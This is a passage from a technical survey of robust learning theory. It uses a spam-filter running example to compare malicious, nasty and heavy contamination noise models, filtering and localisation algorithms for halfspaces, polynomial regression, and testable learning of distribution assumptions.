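The first stage of the ICE learner deletes the pairs from steps 1 and 3, leaving the nasty adversary's file of 9,000 emails. The learner succeeds against every malicious adversary, so it must succeed on this file too. The malicious adversary needs one forgery to remove an email and another to insert one, which explains the factor of two. The nasty noise rate must stay slightly below half the malicious rate because the number of nasty corruptions varies by chance and must almost never exceed 500.

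This argument avoids the problem with D′ because the genuine emails in the malicious adversary's file still follow the original distribution. However, the malicious adversary must see the whole sample, so the learner must withstand strong malicious noise. If the learner's guarantee covers only standard malicious noise, Blanc and Valiant's subsampling method can extend it to strong malicious noise, but this requires a much larger sample.

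The key-side learner is not an ICE learner, and deleting contradictory pairs first would weaken it. An adversary could cancel the roughly 238 genuine emails in a spam block with about as many forgeries, then add 190 more marked legitimate, and the learner would read the bit as 0. This takes about 430 forgeries, more than twice as many as forcing a question mark, but it leaves no contradictions.

### Why the factor of two is necessary

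No conversion for ICE learners can work at a rate of κη with κ above 1/2, again assuming one-way functions exist. The counterexample also has a key side and a value side, but the key side is much smaller and the codewords can have any number of ones. It needs no extractor because each codeword encodes a random key.

If the malicious rate is 5% and κ = 0.6, the nasty rate is 3%. The construction then puts 5.5% of the inputs on the key side, or about 550 emails in 10,000. The nasty adversary can corrupt about 300, enough to replace half of the key-side emails (about 275) with oppositely labeled copies of the other half. Every key-side email then appears with both labels, so the sample no longer indicates the codeword, and no efficient learner can exceed 53% accuracy.

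A malicious adversary has about 500 forgeries, but about 522 genuine key-side emails survive, so it cannot cancel them all, though very little may remain. A majority vote in each block would fail, because the adversary could cancel a block's genuine emails and add one forgery to decide the vote. It could do this in most blocks and flip more than 90% of the bits.

Blanc and colleagues' learner instead sets each bit at random, with odds that depend on the margin of the vote. After deleting contradictory pairs, it subtracts the number of legitimate labels in a block from the number of spam labels and divides by the number of genuine emails it expects there. It then sets the bit to 1 with probability (1 + v)/2, where v is the result, limited to the range from −1 to 1. If forged emails put the wrong label ahead by one, the odds are now close to even. To make a wrong bit certain, the adversary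 needs about twice as many forgeries as the block has genuine emails.

With 500 forgeries against 522 genuine emails, the expected fraction of wrong bits is at most about 48%, however the adversary divides its forgeries among the blocks. Some codes can be list-decoded efficiently from any fraction of wrong bits below one half, so the learner gets a list of candidate keys and tests them on the rest of the mail. The learner's error is at most about 8η.

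### Does the gap occur in practice?

No one would choose these classes to model real data. Yizhi Huang, a co-author of the paper, calls the separating function "unnatural" in an interview for Columbia University's *Voices of CS*, and adds that for natural functions, nasty noise may turn out not to be much harder than malicious noise even when the distribution is fixed. Efficient halfspace learners that withstand nasty noise, such as the one by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, are consistent with this. In *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, one family of algorithms carries over from malicious to nasty noise with only a change of constants.

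Klivans and colleagues narrow the search for a natural example. They show that, for Gaussian inputs or uniform yes/no features, any reasonable class that statistical query algorithms can learn efficiently under agnostic noise is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise. A natural class with a large gap on these distributions would therefore have to be hard for statistical query algorithms even when only labels are corrupt. The separating class is hard in this sense, because relabelling a few blocks is enough to hide its key.

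"Efficient" is used loosely here. Klivans and colleagues' general argument turns an agnostic learner based on degree-ℓ polynomials, which runs in time about d^ℓ for d features, into a nasty-noise learner whose running time has an exponent of order ℓ²/ε⁴. For ℓ = 2 and ε = 10%, that exponent is 40,000 before constants, though they obtain much smaller exponents for many standard classes.

Blanc and colleagues leave open whether using contradictions helps a learner on any natural class, and what property of a class would keep the gap small.

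Suppose a vendor offers the company an efficient filter with a guarantee for malicious noise on one known distribution, and an intruder may have edited the file. The company can't justify just adding η to the promised error, as it could if the guarantee were distribution-independent. If the filter is an ICE learner, the company can cover nasty noise at 5% by asking for a malicious-noise guarantee at slightly more than 10%. It needs no extra data if the guarantee covers strong malicious noise. As a quick check, the company can add contradictory pairs to the training file and see whether the filter changes when the random seed is held fixed. If it does, the filter is not an ICE learner, and the company should ask for a direct proof under nasty noise. Deleting contradictory pairs before training would turn any filter into an ICE learner, but the vendor would then have to prove the malicious-noise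 guarantee again, because a forger could now get genuine emails deleted.

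## Filtering out corrupted points under a known distribution

For halfspaces, whose labels do not hide a cryptographic key, knowing the input distribution helps the learner far more than the adversary. A company that knows what genuine mail looks like can search the training file for suspicious patterns and delete the emails that cause them. Efficient algorithms based on this idea tolerate a noise rate proportional to the target error, regardless of the number of features. No efficient algorithm can do this on arbitrary data if Daniely's or Tiegel's assumption holds.

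### A filter at work

Suppose the company describes each email by 100 numerical measurements, scaled so that genuine mail follows the standard Gaussian distribution. Each measurement then has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the others. Suppose also that the target's boundary passes through the origin. A simple learner negates the vectors of the legitimate emails, averages all 10,000 vectors and uses the average as its word weights.

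On clean data, the average has length about 0.8 in the direction of the target's weights and is close to zero in every perpendicular direction. The filter's error is the angle between its weights and the target's, divided by 180 degrees. Chance variation in 10,000 emails tilts the filter's weights by about 7 degrees, which gives an error of 4%.

A malicious adversary with 500 forgeries places them all 10 units from the origin along a direction v, at right angles to the target's weights, and marks them spam. Their length looks normal because a typical genuine email with 100 measurements also has length 10. But the forgeries add 500 × 10/10,000 = 0.5 to the average along v, which tilts the weights by 34 degrees and raises the error to 19%.

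The attack leaves a trace in the variance. The average squared value along v should be 1, and it is now 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95. In a clean file of this size, chance would keep it between about 0.8 and 1.2 in every direction. A filter can use this as follows:

1. Find the direction along which the emails have the largest average squared value. This is an eigenvector calculation on a 100 × 100 matrix, which takes a fraction of a second.
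2. If the value is no larger than chance explains, stop.
3. Otherwise, find a cutoff along that direction beyond which the file has far more emails than a Gaussian would.
4. Delete the emails beyond the cutoff and return to step 1.

Step 1 finds the direction v. Under a Gaussian distribution, fewer than one in 9,500 emails should lie more than 4 units out along v, but the file has 500 there. The filter deletes them, along with perhaps one genuine email, and the error returns to about 4%.

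To escape deletion, the adversary must move its forgeries closer to the origin. If they sit 2 units away along v, with ordinary values in the other directions, they raise the average squared value only to 1.15, which chance could explain. But they now shift the average by only 0.1, and the error is about 6%. In general, if forgeries make up a fraction η of the file and contribute B to the average squared value along some direction, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality they can shift the average in that direction by at most √(ηB), so a large shift requires a large increase in variance.

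A nasty adversary can also delete genuine emails. If it removes the 500 emails furthest along v, it shifts the average by about 0.1. The shift is small because a Gaussian has few emails far from the centre. With heavier tails, deleting a few emails could shift the average much more.

### Shrinking the band around the boundary

In 2005, Adam Kalai, Adam Klivans, Yishay Mansour and Rocco Servedio showed that the averaging learner tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order ε/√d when points are spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions. They raised this rate to about ε/d^(1/4) by deleting pairs of points that lie too close together, since genuine points on a high-dimensional sphere are well separated.

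Klivans, Philip Long and Servedio introduced the variance test in 2009. Their algorithm tolerates a noise rate of order ε²/log(d/ε) on the sphere, which depends only logarithmically on the number of features d. At 10% error, ignoring constants, this exceeds the 2005 rate only beyond about three billion features. The algorithm also tolerates a rate of order ε³/log²(d/ε) for isotropic log-concave distributions. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave, and isotropic if it has mean zero and variance 1 in every direction.

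Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, removed the dependence on d. Their algorithm tolerates malicious noise at a rate of Cε, for some constant C, on any isotropic log-concave distribution. Only the constant can be improved, because of Kearns and Li's limit of ε/(1 + ε).

The algorithm minimises the hinge loss, a penalty that is zero for emails well on the correct side of the boundary and grows in proportion to the distance on the wrong side. One forged email far on the wrong side can incur a bigger penalty than hundreds of genuine ones, so plain hinge-loss minimisation tolerates only about ε²/√d. Awasthi and colleagues limit the damage by working in rounds, each of which concentrates on emails near the current boundary:

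1. Keep only the emails in a band around the current boundary.
2. Give each a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weighted variance is small in every direction close to the current weights, while most of the total weight remains.
3. Minimise the weighted hinge loss over halfspaces close to the current one.
4. Halve the width of the band, roughly, and repeat.

The halfspaces still under consideration agree on nearly all emails outside the band. The band holds a small share of the emails, so the new halfspace only has to reach a fixed error there, such as 10%. Each round therefore cuts the overall error by a constant factor, and about log₂(1/ε) rounds are enough.

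The adversary does best by putting all its forgeries in the band. If the genuine emails follow a Gaussian distribution, a band extending half a unit on each side of the boundary contains about 3,640 of the 9,500 genuine emails, so 500 forgeries make up 12% of the band. When the band narrows to a tenth of a unit on each side, it contains about 760 genuine emails, and the forgeries make up 40%. If it narrows a little further, the forgeries outnumber the genuine emails and the rounds must stop. The band can therefore shrink only to a width proportional to η, which is why the final error is a constant multiple of η.

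The learner needs labels only for emails in the band, so the number of labels grows with a power of log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. This is useful if the company pays staff to label its mail.

The original analysis required a sample of order d³, up to logarithms, and later work reduced this to d². In 2021, Shen proved that essentially the same algorithm needs only about d/ε emails, which is close to the minimum needed even with clean data. The improvement comes from a sharper bound on how far a random sample's variance in any direction can be from its true value. The same bound holds for Shen's batched version of nasty noise.

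### Nasty noise and richer rules

Both the 2009 and 2013 algorithms require a boundary through the origin. For a spam filter on symmetric data, this means that half of all mail must be spam. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) removed this restriction for Gaussian inputs. Its polynomial-time algorithm learns any halfspace to error O(η) from a single batch of data with nasty noise.

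The algorithm first applies a filter like the one above, which gives an error of order η√(log(1/η)). The √(log(1/η)) factor arises because the most extreme 5% of a Gaussian lies out in the tail, where forged or deleted emails have more effect on an average. To remove this factor, the algorithm discards emails at random so that the rest follow a new Gaussian squeezed around the current boundary, then learns again from those. Squeezing increases the share of forgeries, but it also makes small errors in the boundary easier to detect. These two effects nearly cancel, and repeated squeezing reduces the error to O(η).

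The same paper extends the filter from directions to polynomials. The averaging learner estimates the degree-1 Chow parameters, which are the averages of each measurement times the label. The degree-k Chow parameters also include the average of the label times every product of up to k measurements, so for 100 measurements and k = 2 there are 5,151 of them. A forger can distort one of these averages by sending emails on which some polynomial p is unusually large. This inflates the average of p², and an eigenvector calculation over all the products finds such a polynomial. The filter then deletes the emails with extreme values of p and repeats. Detecting an inflated average requires knowing the moments of the distribution up to degree 2k.

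Diakonikolas and colleagues used this to give the first efficient algorithms under malicious or nasty noise for two richer classes:

- A polynomial threshold function labels an email spam when a polynomial of degree k is positive. The error is about η^(1/(k+1)). At 5% noise and k = 2, this is 37% before constants.
- An intersection of k halfspaces labels an email spam when all k halfspaces do. The algorithm uses the degree-2 Chow parameters to find the k or so directions that matter, ignores the rest and searches the small space that remains. The error is polynomial in k and η.

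The second result is striking because nobody had an efficient algorithm for intersections of even two halfspaces on arbitrary clean data.

### Yes/no features are harder

The company's original features record whether words occur. Localisation fails on such data, even under the uniform distribution, because a thin band around the boundary can contain a large share of the emails. Suppose the target gives two words equal weight and ignores the others. If a word counts as +1 when present and −1 when absent, the two values sum to zero for half of all emails, so every band around the boundary contains at least half the emails.

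For halfspaces on such data, the filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues gives an error of 2^(−Ω((log(1/η))^(1/3))), which goes to zero very slowly as η does. If the hidden constant were 1, the error would be about 32% at 5% noise and still about 15% with one corrupted email in a million.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues found the first algorithm whose error is a power of η and whose running time is polynomial in both d and 1/ε. It first identifies the words with the most influence on the label. The target then falls into one of two cases, by a known structural theorem. The algorithm tries both and checks which worked.

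In the sparse case, a few influential words almost determine the label. The learner needs so few emails that its sample probably contains no corrupted ones, and linear programming finds the weights. In the other case, the remaining words have small weights of similar size. Their combined contribution behaves like Gaussian noise, so the chance of a spam label rises smoothly with the combined contribution of the influential words. The learner fits this curve to find the large weights, then minimises a convex loss to find the small ones.

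The exponent in their proof is 1/25 for agnostic noise, though they expect that it can be improved. At 5% noise, 0.05^(1/25) is 89%, which is worse than guessing. Guaranteeing an error of 10% would require a noise rate below 10^(−25). The theorem shows that polynomial running time is possible with discrete data, but it gives no useful error guarantee for a real mailbox.

### Fitting a polynomial after filtering

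Each algorithm so far is fast but has an error above the 2η that ERM achieves. For agnostic noise, Kalai and colleagues' polynomial regression achieves a lower error than these algorithms but takes longer to run. It labels spam +1 and legitimate messages −1, finds the polynomial p of degree ℓ that minimizes the average of |y − p(x)| on the training file, and then classifies messages by applying a threshold to p(x). The method works for any class whose rules can be approximated well by low-degree polynomials.

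Wrong labels do little harm here because, if p* approximates the target, flipping a label raises |y − p*(x)| only from about 0 to about 2. But a forged input can raise the error without limit. If p* is a cubic that equals 100,000 on a forged email far from the origin, that one email adds 10 to the average error over 10,000 emails, and regression will return a different polynomial. Researchers therefore believed that low-degree approximation protects only against wrong labels.

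*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* shows that it is also enough for nasty noise. The algorithm filters the emails, without looking at their labels, and then runs polynomial regression on what is left. Besides the training file, the filter needs a reference sample of genuine unlabelled mail, such as the server log mentioned earlier, and a number R that sets how selective it is:

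1. Collect the test polynomials, which are all those of a chosen degree whose average absolute value on the reference mail is tiny and whose average square is bounded.
2. Delete every email on which some test polynomial takes an extreme value.
3. Find the test polynomial with the largest total over the remaining emails. This is a convex optimisation problem.
4. If the total is at most ε times the sample size, stop.
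5. Otherwise, find the lowest cutoff at which the share of emails with absolute values above it is at least R times the share in the reference mail, plus a small allowance. Delete those emails and return to step 3.

Such a cutoff always exists. The polynomial's average absolute value is the sum of the shares above every possible cutoff. If the file's share were below R times the reference share at every cutoff, the polynomial's average absolute value on the file would be below R times a tiny number, and the algorithm would already have stopped at step 4.

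The cutoff rule also ensures that at most about one in R of the emails deleted in step 5 is genuine. When the filter stops, every polynomial with a small enough average absolute value on genuine mail also has a small total on the filtered file.

### Why approximation is enough

The filter has no access to p*, the polynomial that approximates the target. But the target takes only the values +1 and −1, so p*(x)² is close to 1 on most uncorrupted points. The polynomial q(x) = p*(x)² − 1 therefore has a tiny average absolute value on uncorrupted points, which makes it one of the test polynomials if the filter uses degree 2ℓ. Earlier filters controlled only squares or nonnegative polynomials, so they didn't cover q, which can be negative.

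Suppose the filter stops when the total of q is at most 100, and all 500 forgeries are still in the file. If we ignore the small contribution of genuine mail, the squares of p* on the forgeries add up to at most 600. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of p* on the forgeries add up to at most √(500 × 600), or about 548. Each of the 500 labels adds at most 1 to the error, so the forgeries contribute at most 1,048 to the total of |y − p*(x)|. The number of mistakes is at most half the total error, so the forgeries add at most 524 to this bound, slightly more than the 500 that the same number of wrong labels would add.

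The full guarantee is an error of 2η + ε. With R = 2, the filter deletes at most about one genuine email for every forgery. Suppose it deletes 300 of the 500 forgeries, and so at most 300 genuine emails. The 200 remaining forgeries can cause about 200 mistakes on genuine mail. The output may also be wrong on the 300 genuine emails that the filter deleted and the 500 that the adversary removed. The total is 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 emails, and it would be the same however many forgeries the filter caught.

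The theorem holds for any hypercontractive distribution, meaning one under which a polynomial's average size limits its rare large values. Hypercontractive distributions include all log-concave distributions and all distributions over independent yes/no features.

The running time for intersections of k halfspaces on Gaussian or uniform yes/no data is d^Õ(log(k)/ε⁸), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The best earlier algorithm of this type had k⁶ in the exponent instead of log k, and a weaker error bound of 4η + ε. The theorem also gives the first non-trivial results under nasty noise for convex sets on Gaussian data and for monotone functions, for which adding a word can change the label only from legitimate to spam.

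Another example is constant-depth circuits, which combine conditions through a fixed number t of layers of "and" and "or". The rule "spam if any of these conjunctions holds" has two layers. For circuits with s gates on uniform yes/no features, the running time is d^O((log s)^(t−1) log(1/ε)), which matches the best known bound for agnostic noise. Earlier work on nasty noise had an unspecified multiple of t in place of t − 1. The exponent of d grows only logarithmically in 1/ε because the approximation improves very quickly as the degree rises.

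The randomised learners of Klivans and colleagues, with error η + ε, are also faster. On Gaussian or uniform yes/no data, learning a single halfspace takes d^Õ(1/ε²) time, and learning an intersection of k halfspaces takes d^Õ(log(k)/ε²). These times are polynomial in d only when ε is fixed. For a single halfspace with ε = 10% and d = 100, the bound is 10^200 steps, ignoring hidden factors. Learning decision trees of size s on uniform yes/no features is much faster, at d^O(log(s/ε)). With s = 10 and the same ε and d, this is about 10^13 steps if the constant is 1 and the logarithm has base 2.

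### When most of the file is hostile

In the heavy-contamination model, suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 emails are forgeries, so that Q, the ratio of all emails to genuine ones, is 2. The learner is compared with the rule in the class that best fits the whole file, counting all of that rule's mistakes as if they were on genuine emails. If that rule disagrees with 200 of the 10,000 emails, the learner's error is guaranteed to be at most 200/5,000 = 4%, plus ε. The guarantee isn't useful if no rule in the class fits the file well.

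Low-degree approximation is no longer enough. An approximating polynomial follows its rule on average over genuine mail, but it may depart from the rule on the forgeries, and these now make up half the file. The learner needs sandwiching polynomials, a pair with

p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x,

whose average gap on genuine mail is tiny. The gap p_up − p_down is itself a polynomial, so the filter forces its total to be small on the remaining file, forgeries included. The rule f lies between the two polynomials everywhere. On nearly every remaining email, p_down is therefore close to f, and polynomial regression fits the file about as well as f does. The filter uses R = 2Q/ε, so it loses few genuine emails even though it may delete thousands of forgeries.

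Sandwiching is a much stronger requirement. At ε = 10% and Q = 2, the exponent for intersections of k halfspaces is of order k⁶, compared with log k for nasty noise.

Monotone functions show that some stronger requirement is unavoidable. Suppose the true rule labels all mail spam or all mail legitimate, and the adversary adds an equal number of random emails with the opposite label. A monotone function can't fit the file if an email marked legitimate contains every word of an email marked spam. With 100 words, the chance that one random email contains every word of another is (3/4)^100, or about 3 × 10^(−13). A file of 10,000 emails almost certainly has no such pair, so some monotone function fits the whole file. The guarantee then requires an error of at most ε, but the learner can't tell which half of the file is genuine. Any successful learner needs a number of emails exponential in d,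 whereas under nasty noise about 2^Õ(√d) emails are enough for constant ε.

### Noise that need not shrink with the error

All the guarantees above limit the error to some function of η, so the company can reach 1% error only if the corruption rate is below 1%. A learner can reach any error at a fixed noise rate if there is both a margin and genuine mail that forms concentrated clusters. Kunal Talwar showed this in 2020 for wrong labels, and Shen extended it to malicious noise in the 2024 paper on constant noise rates.

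This is consistent with Kearns and Li's limit of ε/(1 + ε) because the two assumptions rule out the case their argument relies on. That case is a rare kind of email, making up about ε of the mail, on which two candidate rules disagree and which the adversary can match with forgeries. Under the two assumptions, nearly every genuine email belongs to a cluster that holds a fixed share of the mail, and the margin keeps each cluster on one side of the boundary. The genuine emails in a cluster therefore outnumber a few forgeries placed among them.

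Zeng and Shen (2026), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, give a version for targets that depend on only s of the d features. Genuine mail must be an equal mixture of at most 64 log-concave clusters, with standard deviation at most 1/√d in every direction. The margin must be at least 8(log(1/ε) + 1)/√d. The algorithm has no rounds:

1. Weight the emails so that the weighted variance is small in every nearly sparse direction. Finding the worst sparse direction is NP-hard, so the algorithm solves a relaxed version as a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation.
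2. Minimise the weighted hinge loss once, over weight vectors of length at most 1 whose absolute entries add up to at most √s.

To see why step 2 works, suppose the chosen halfspace misclassified an email from a dense cluster. The email's many genuine neighbours would pull the halfspace towards the target, and the bounded variance limits how hard the forgeries can pull the other way. The halfspace therefore couldn't have been the minimum.

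The constants make the conditions very restrictive. At 10% error, with natural logarithms, the margin must be at least 26 times the largest standard deviation allowed for a cluster. The proof covers noise rates up to 2^(−28), or about four emails in a billion. Zeng and Shen say that more careful constants would give 2^(−9)/k² for k clusters, which is about 20 emails in 10,000 for a single cluster. The sample size is of order s² log⁵ d, up to factors that depend on ε and δ. For s = 5 and d = 10,000 this is 1.7 million, so it takes tens of millions of features before the algorithm needs fewer samples than methods whose sample size grows in proportion to d.

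### Comparing the guarantees

In the table, "polynomial" means polynomial in both d and 1/ε.

| Work | Noise | Genuine inputs | Rules | Error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klivans, Long and Servedio | malicious | uniform on a sphere | halfspaces through the origin | order √η, up to logarithms | polynomial |
| Awasthi and colleagues | malicious | isotropic log-concave | halfspaces through the origin | O(η) | polynomial |
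| Shen (2021) | nasty, in batches | isotropic log-concave | halfspaces through the origin | O(η) | polynomial |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | nasty | Gaussian | all halfspaces | O(η) | polynomial |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | nasty | uniform yes/no | all halfspaces | a small power of η, plus ε | polynomial |
| *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* | nasty | Gaussian or uniform yes/no | intersections of k halfspaces | 2η + ε | d^Õ(log(k)/ε⁸) |
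| Klivans and colleagues | nasty | Gaussian or uniform yes/no | intersections of k halfspaces | η + ε, randomised | d^Õ(log(k)/ε²) |
| Zeng and Shen | malicious | tight clusters and a margin | sparse halfspaces | any ε, if η ≤ 2^(−28) | polynomial |

For a file with 5% nasty noise and roughly Gaussian measurements, the algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues is the natural starting point. The company should ask for the constant hidden in O(η), because a constant of 10 would make the guarantee worthless. The basic variance filter takes little enough compute to run before training in any case, as long as the company has trusted mail from which to estimate the expected variances.

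The polynomial methods have the best error guarantees but need far too much data and time. The 2025 theorem requires a sample of order d^(4ℓ+1)/ε⁶. At d = 100 and ε = 10%, this is 10^16 emails even for ℓ = 1, a degree too low for an accurate approximation.

### What stays hard on well-behaved data

The exponent of 1/ε² probably reflects the difficulty of the problem rather than a weakness of the method. For agnostic noise on Gaussian or uniform yes/no inputs, polynomial regression is essentially the best that statistical query algorithms can do. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Conditional Classification with Halfspaces* (Huang and Juba, 2025) builds on a hardness result for agnostic learning of halfspaces on Gaussian data, and studies a related problem where the learner also chooses which part of the data to classify. It proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm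 of any kind can guarantee an error of opt + O(1/(log d)^(1/2+α)) on this problem for any α > 0, where opt is the lowest possible error. Polynomial regression is consistent with this kind of limit, since d^(1/ε²) is not polynomial in d when ε shrinks that fast.

A multiplicative loss is easier to achieve. For the case where only the labels are corrupt, Amit Daniely combined localisation with polynomial regression to reach error (1 + μ)opt + ε in polynomial time for any fixed μ > 0.

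These agnostic lower bounds measure error against the corrupted labels, so they don't directly rule out a fast learner with error η + ε against the target. They do apply if the company drops the assumption that some halfspace labels all genuine mail correctly and instead wants to come within ε of the best halfspace, which is the more realistic goal for spam filtering.

Noisy parities are hard to learn even when every input is genuine and uniform. Each label indicates whether an odd number of words from a hidden list occur, and a random 5% of the labels are wrong. If the list has three words, knowing whether two of them occur doesn't help predict the label. In general, a parity of k words is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below k, so polynomial regression needs degree k. Filtering can't help because none of the inputs are forged.

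This difficulty also applies to halfspaces. If the hidden list has three words, the halfspace "spam if at most one of them occurs" agrees with the parity on 75% of emails. For a longer list with an odd number k of words, the best such halfspace beats 50% by only about 0.4/√k. An agnostic halfspace learner with ε of that order would detect the hidden parity. At that ε, d^(1/ε²) steps is roughly d^k, up to a constant in the exponent, which is similar to trying every list of k words. A learner whose exponent grew like 1/ε^(2−β), for some β > 0, would therefore lead to a faster algorithm for noisy parity. Chandrasekaran and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the current running time is optimal for reaching opt + ε.

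## Testing the distribution assumption on the data

The filtering algorithms are guaranteed to have low error only if genuine mail follows the assumed distribution. If the company's measurements are not Gaussian, a theorem about Gaussian inputs does not apply to its filter, and the company cannot detect this from the algorithm's output.

*Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) explains that a held-out test is not enough to determine whether a learner has met its guarantee. Suppose a learner's error should be within 1 percentage point of the best halfspace's, and its rule gets 25% of the held-out emails wrong. Every halfspace may be wrong on at least 24% of the mail, in which case the learner has met its guarantee. Or some halfspace may be nearly perfect, and the learner missed it because the data broke its assumption.

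Measured error still gives an upper bound on a halfspace's error on genuine mail, whatever the distribution. If a halfspace disagrees with 800 of the 10,000 emails and the adversary corrupted at most 500, it is wrong on at most 1,300 emails in the clean sample, and so on at most 13% of genuine mail, apart from sampling error. But the company can't tell from this whether a much better halfspace exists.

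### Accept with a guarantee, or reject

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's framework, called testable learning, lets the algorithm refuse. It receives labelled examples from an unknown distribution and either rejects them or outputs a rule. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

- Soundness: if the algorithm outputs a rule, the rule's error is at most opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error of any rule in the class. This must hold for every input distribution.
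- Completeness: if the inputs follow the assumed distribution, the algorithm accepts.

As in agnostic learning, an error is a disagreement with the given label. On other distributions, the algorithm may accept or reject, but any rule it outputs must be good enough.

Testing the distribution itself would take far too many examples. Distinguishing d uniform yes/no features from every distribution at total variation distance ε or more takes about 2^(d/2)/ε² examples, which is 10^17 emails for 100 words and ε = 10%. For Gaussian data, no finite number is enough. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari, 2022) gives a short proof, in which the data source picks at random from a very long list of points drawn in advance from the Gaussian. This source is discrete, so its total variation distance from the Gaussian is 1, the maximum. Yet if the list has 10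 billion entries, a sample of 10,000 contains a repeat only about 0.5% of the time, and without a repeat it looks exactly like a Gaussian sample.

### Matching moments

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester checks only averages of products of measurements, which are called moments:

1. Reject if too many emails have a measurement beyond a large cutoff. Otherwise discard those few emails.
2. Compute the average of every product of up to k measurements.
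3. Compare each average with its Gaussian value. This is 0 for x₁, 1 for x₁², 3 for x₁⁴ and 1 for x₁²x₂².
4. Reject if any average is off by more than a tiny tolerance. Otherwise run polynomial regression.

The source with 10 billion entries can pass this test, but passing it does no harm when the rule is a halfspace. Gollakota and colleagues prove this using only the fact that the data's moments are close to Gaussian. Their proof uses sandwiching polynomials, which are pairs that enclose a rule from below and above and are close together on average. The gap between the two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average is a weighted sum of moments. If every moment of the data is within δ of its Gaussian value, the average gap on the data exceeds the Gaussian gap by at most δ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. The lower polynomial therefore stays close to the halfspace on the data,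 and regression finds a polynomial that fits the labels about as well as the halfspace does.

An ordinary approximating polynomial p would not be enough. The average of |p(x) − f(x)| can be small on Gaussian data and large on other data with the same moments, because |p(x) − f(x)| is not a polynomial.

Gollakota and colleagues reduced the running time for halfspaces from d^Õ(1/ε⁴) to d^Õ(1/ε²), which matches the best known agnostic learner without a test. Neither version is practical. At ε = 10%, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's formula sets k at about 281,000. Even with k = 4, the test would have to check 4.6 million averages for 100 measurements, each to within 5 × 10^(−9). Estimating the average of x₁²x₂² that precisely takes more than 10^17 emails.

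For some classes, testing the distribution assumption takes far more time than learning. For fixed ε, convex sets on Gaussian data can be learned in about d^Õ(√d) time, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any algorithm that also tests the assumption needs 2^Ω(d) time. Their proof uses a source that draws from an exponentially long list of Gaussian points. In high dimensions, few of these points lie in the convex hull of the others, so nearly every labelling of the list fits some convex set. If the source labels the points by coin tosses, some convex set almost always fits the labels perfectly, but no learner can predict the label of an unseen point better than chance, and no tester with a smaller sample can distinguish the source from a Gaussian. The known nasty-noise learner for convex sets therefore relies on an assumption that no algorithm can test in comparable time.

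### Polynomial-time tests for halfspaces

A company that accepts a larger error can use a much faster test. *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gave the first algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, with error O(opt) + ε for boundaries through the origin. The algorithm checks a fixed number of moments, finds a rough boundary by averaging, then refines it by localisation, with further tests in each round.

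The last test bounds the share of mail between the learned boundary and the target's. On Gaussian data, two boundaries at a small angle δ disagree on a share of the mail proportional to δ. On other data, they could disagree on much more. The algorithm has no access to the target's boundary, so it cuts the space into slabs of width δ parallel to its own. It checks that each slab holds a share of at most order δ and that, within each slab, the variance in every direction parallel to the boundary is at most 2. In the i-th slab, the two boundaries disagree only on emails at least about i units out in one particular direction. By Chebyshev's inequality, these make up at most order 1/i² of the slab. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is less than 2, the total disagreement is at most order δ.

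*Efficient Testable Learning of General Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to all halfspaces, but with an error of Õ(√opt) + ε. If opt is 5%, its square root is about 22%. When spam is the rarer label, the algorithm averages the emails marked spam and draws a line from the origin through that average. This line crosses the target's boundary. The algorithm tries many points along the line and resamples the emails around each one. For at least one of these points, the boundary passes almost through the centre of the resampled emails.

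*Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (2023) later extended the framework with universal testers, which must accept every distribution in a family instead of a single one. This helps because a company seldom knows its exact distribution. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) gives a proper learner, which returns a halfspace instead of a polynomial rule. The learner must be able to query the labels of emails it constructs. Without these queries, the error bound rises to 3·opt + ε. In November 2026, *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* extended the idea to property testing, where the algorithm only decides whether an unknown rule is close to a halfspace.

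### When the file under test is corrupted

Testable learning assumes independent examples from one distribution, and the data no longer satisfy this after a nasty adversary has changed some of them. Soundness mostly still holds. If a moment test accepts, the output's error on this file is within ε of the best halfspace's. The counting argument used for ERM then shows that the output's error on genuine mail is at most 2η + ε, even if that mail is not Gaussian.

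Completeness fails when an attacker can corrupt the data. With k = 4 and 100 measurements, placing one email in 15 billion at x₁ = 3 pushes the average of x₁⁴ outside the tolerance. More generally, Goel, Shetty and colleagues point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) that moment tests can reject distributions at a total variation distance of only ε/d^O(k) from the assumed one. So even an attacker who cannot corrupt the filter can prevent the company from getting one by making the test reject the data.

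A tolerant tester must also accept whenever the inputs are within total variation distance τ of the assumed distribution. Goel and colleagues built the first efficient tolerant testers. They replaced moment matching with a check that, for every low-degree polynomial p, the average of p(x)² is not much larger than its Gaussian value. If the check fails, the tester deletes the emails responsible. This method requires sandwiching polynomials whose squared gap is small on average, and takes d^Õ(1/ε⁴) time for halfspaces.

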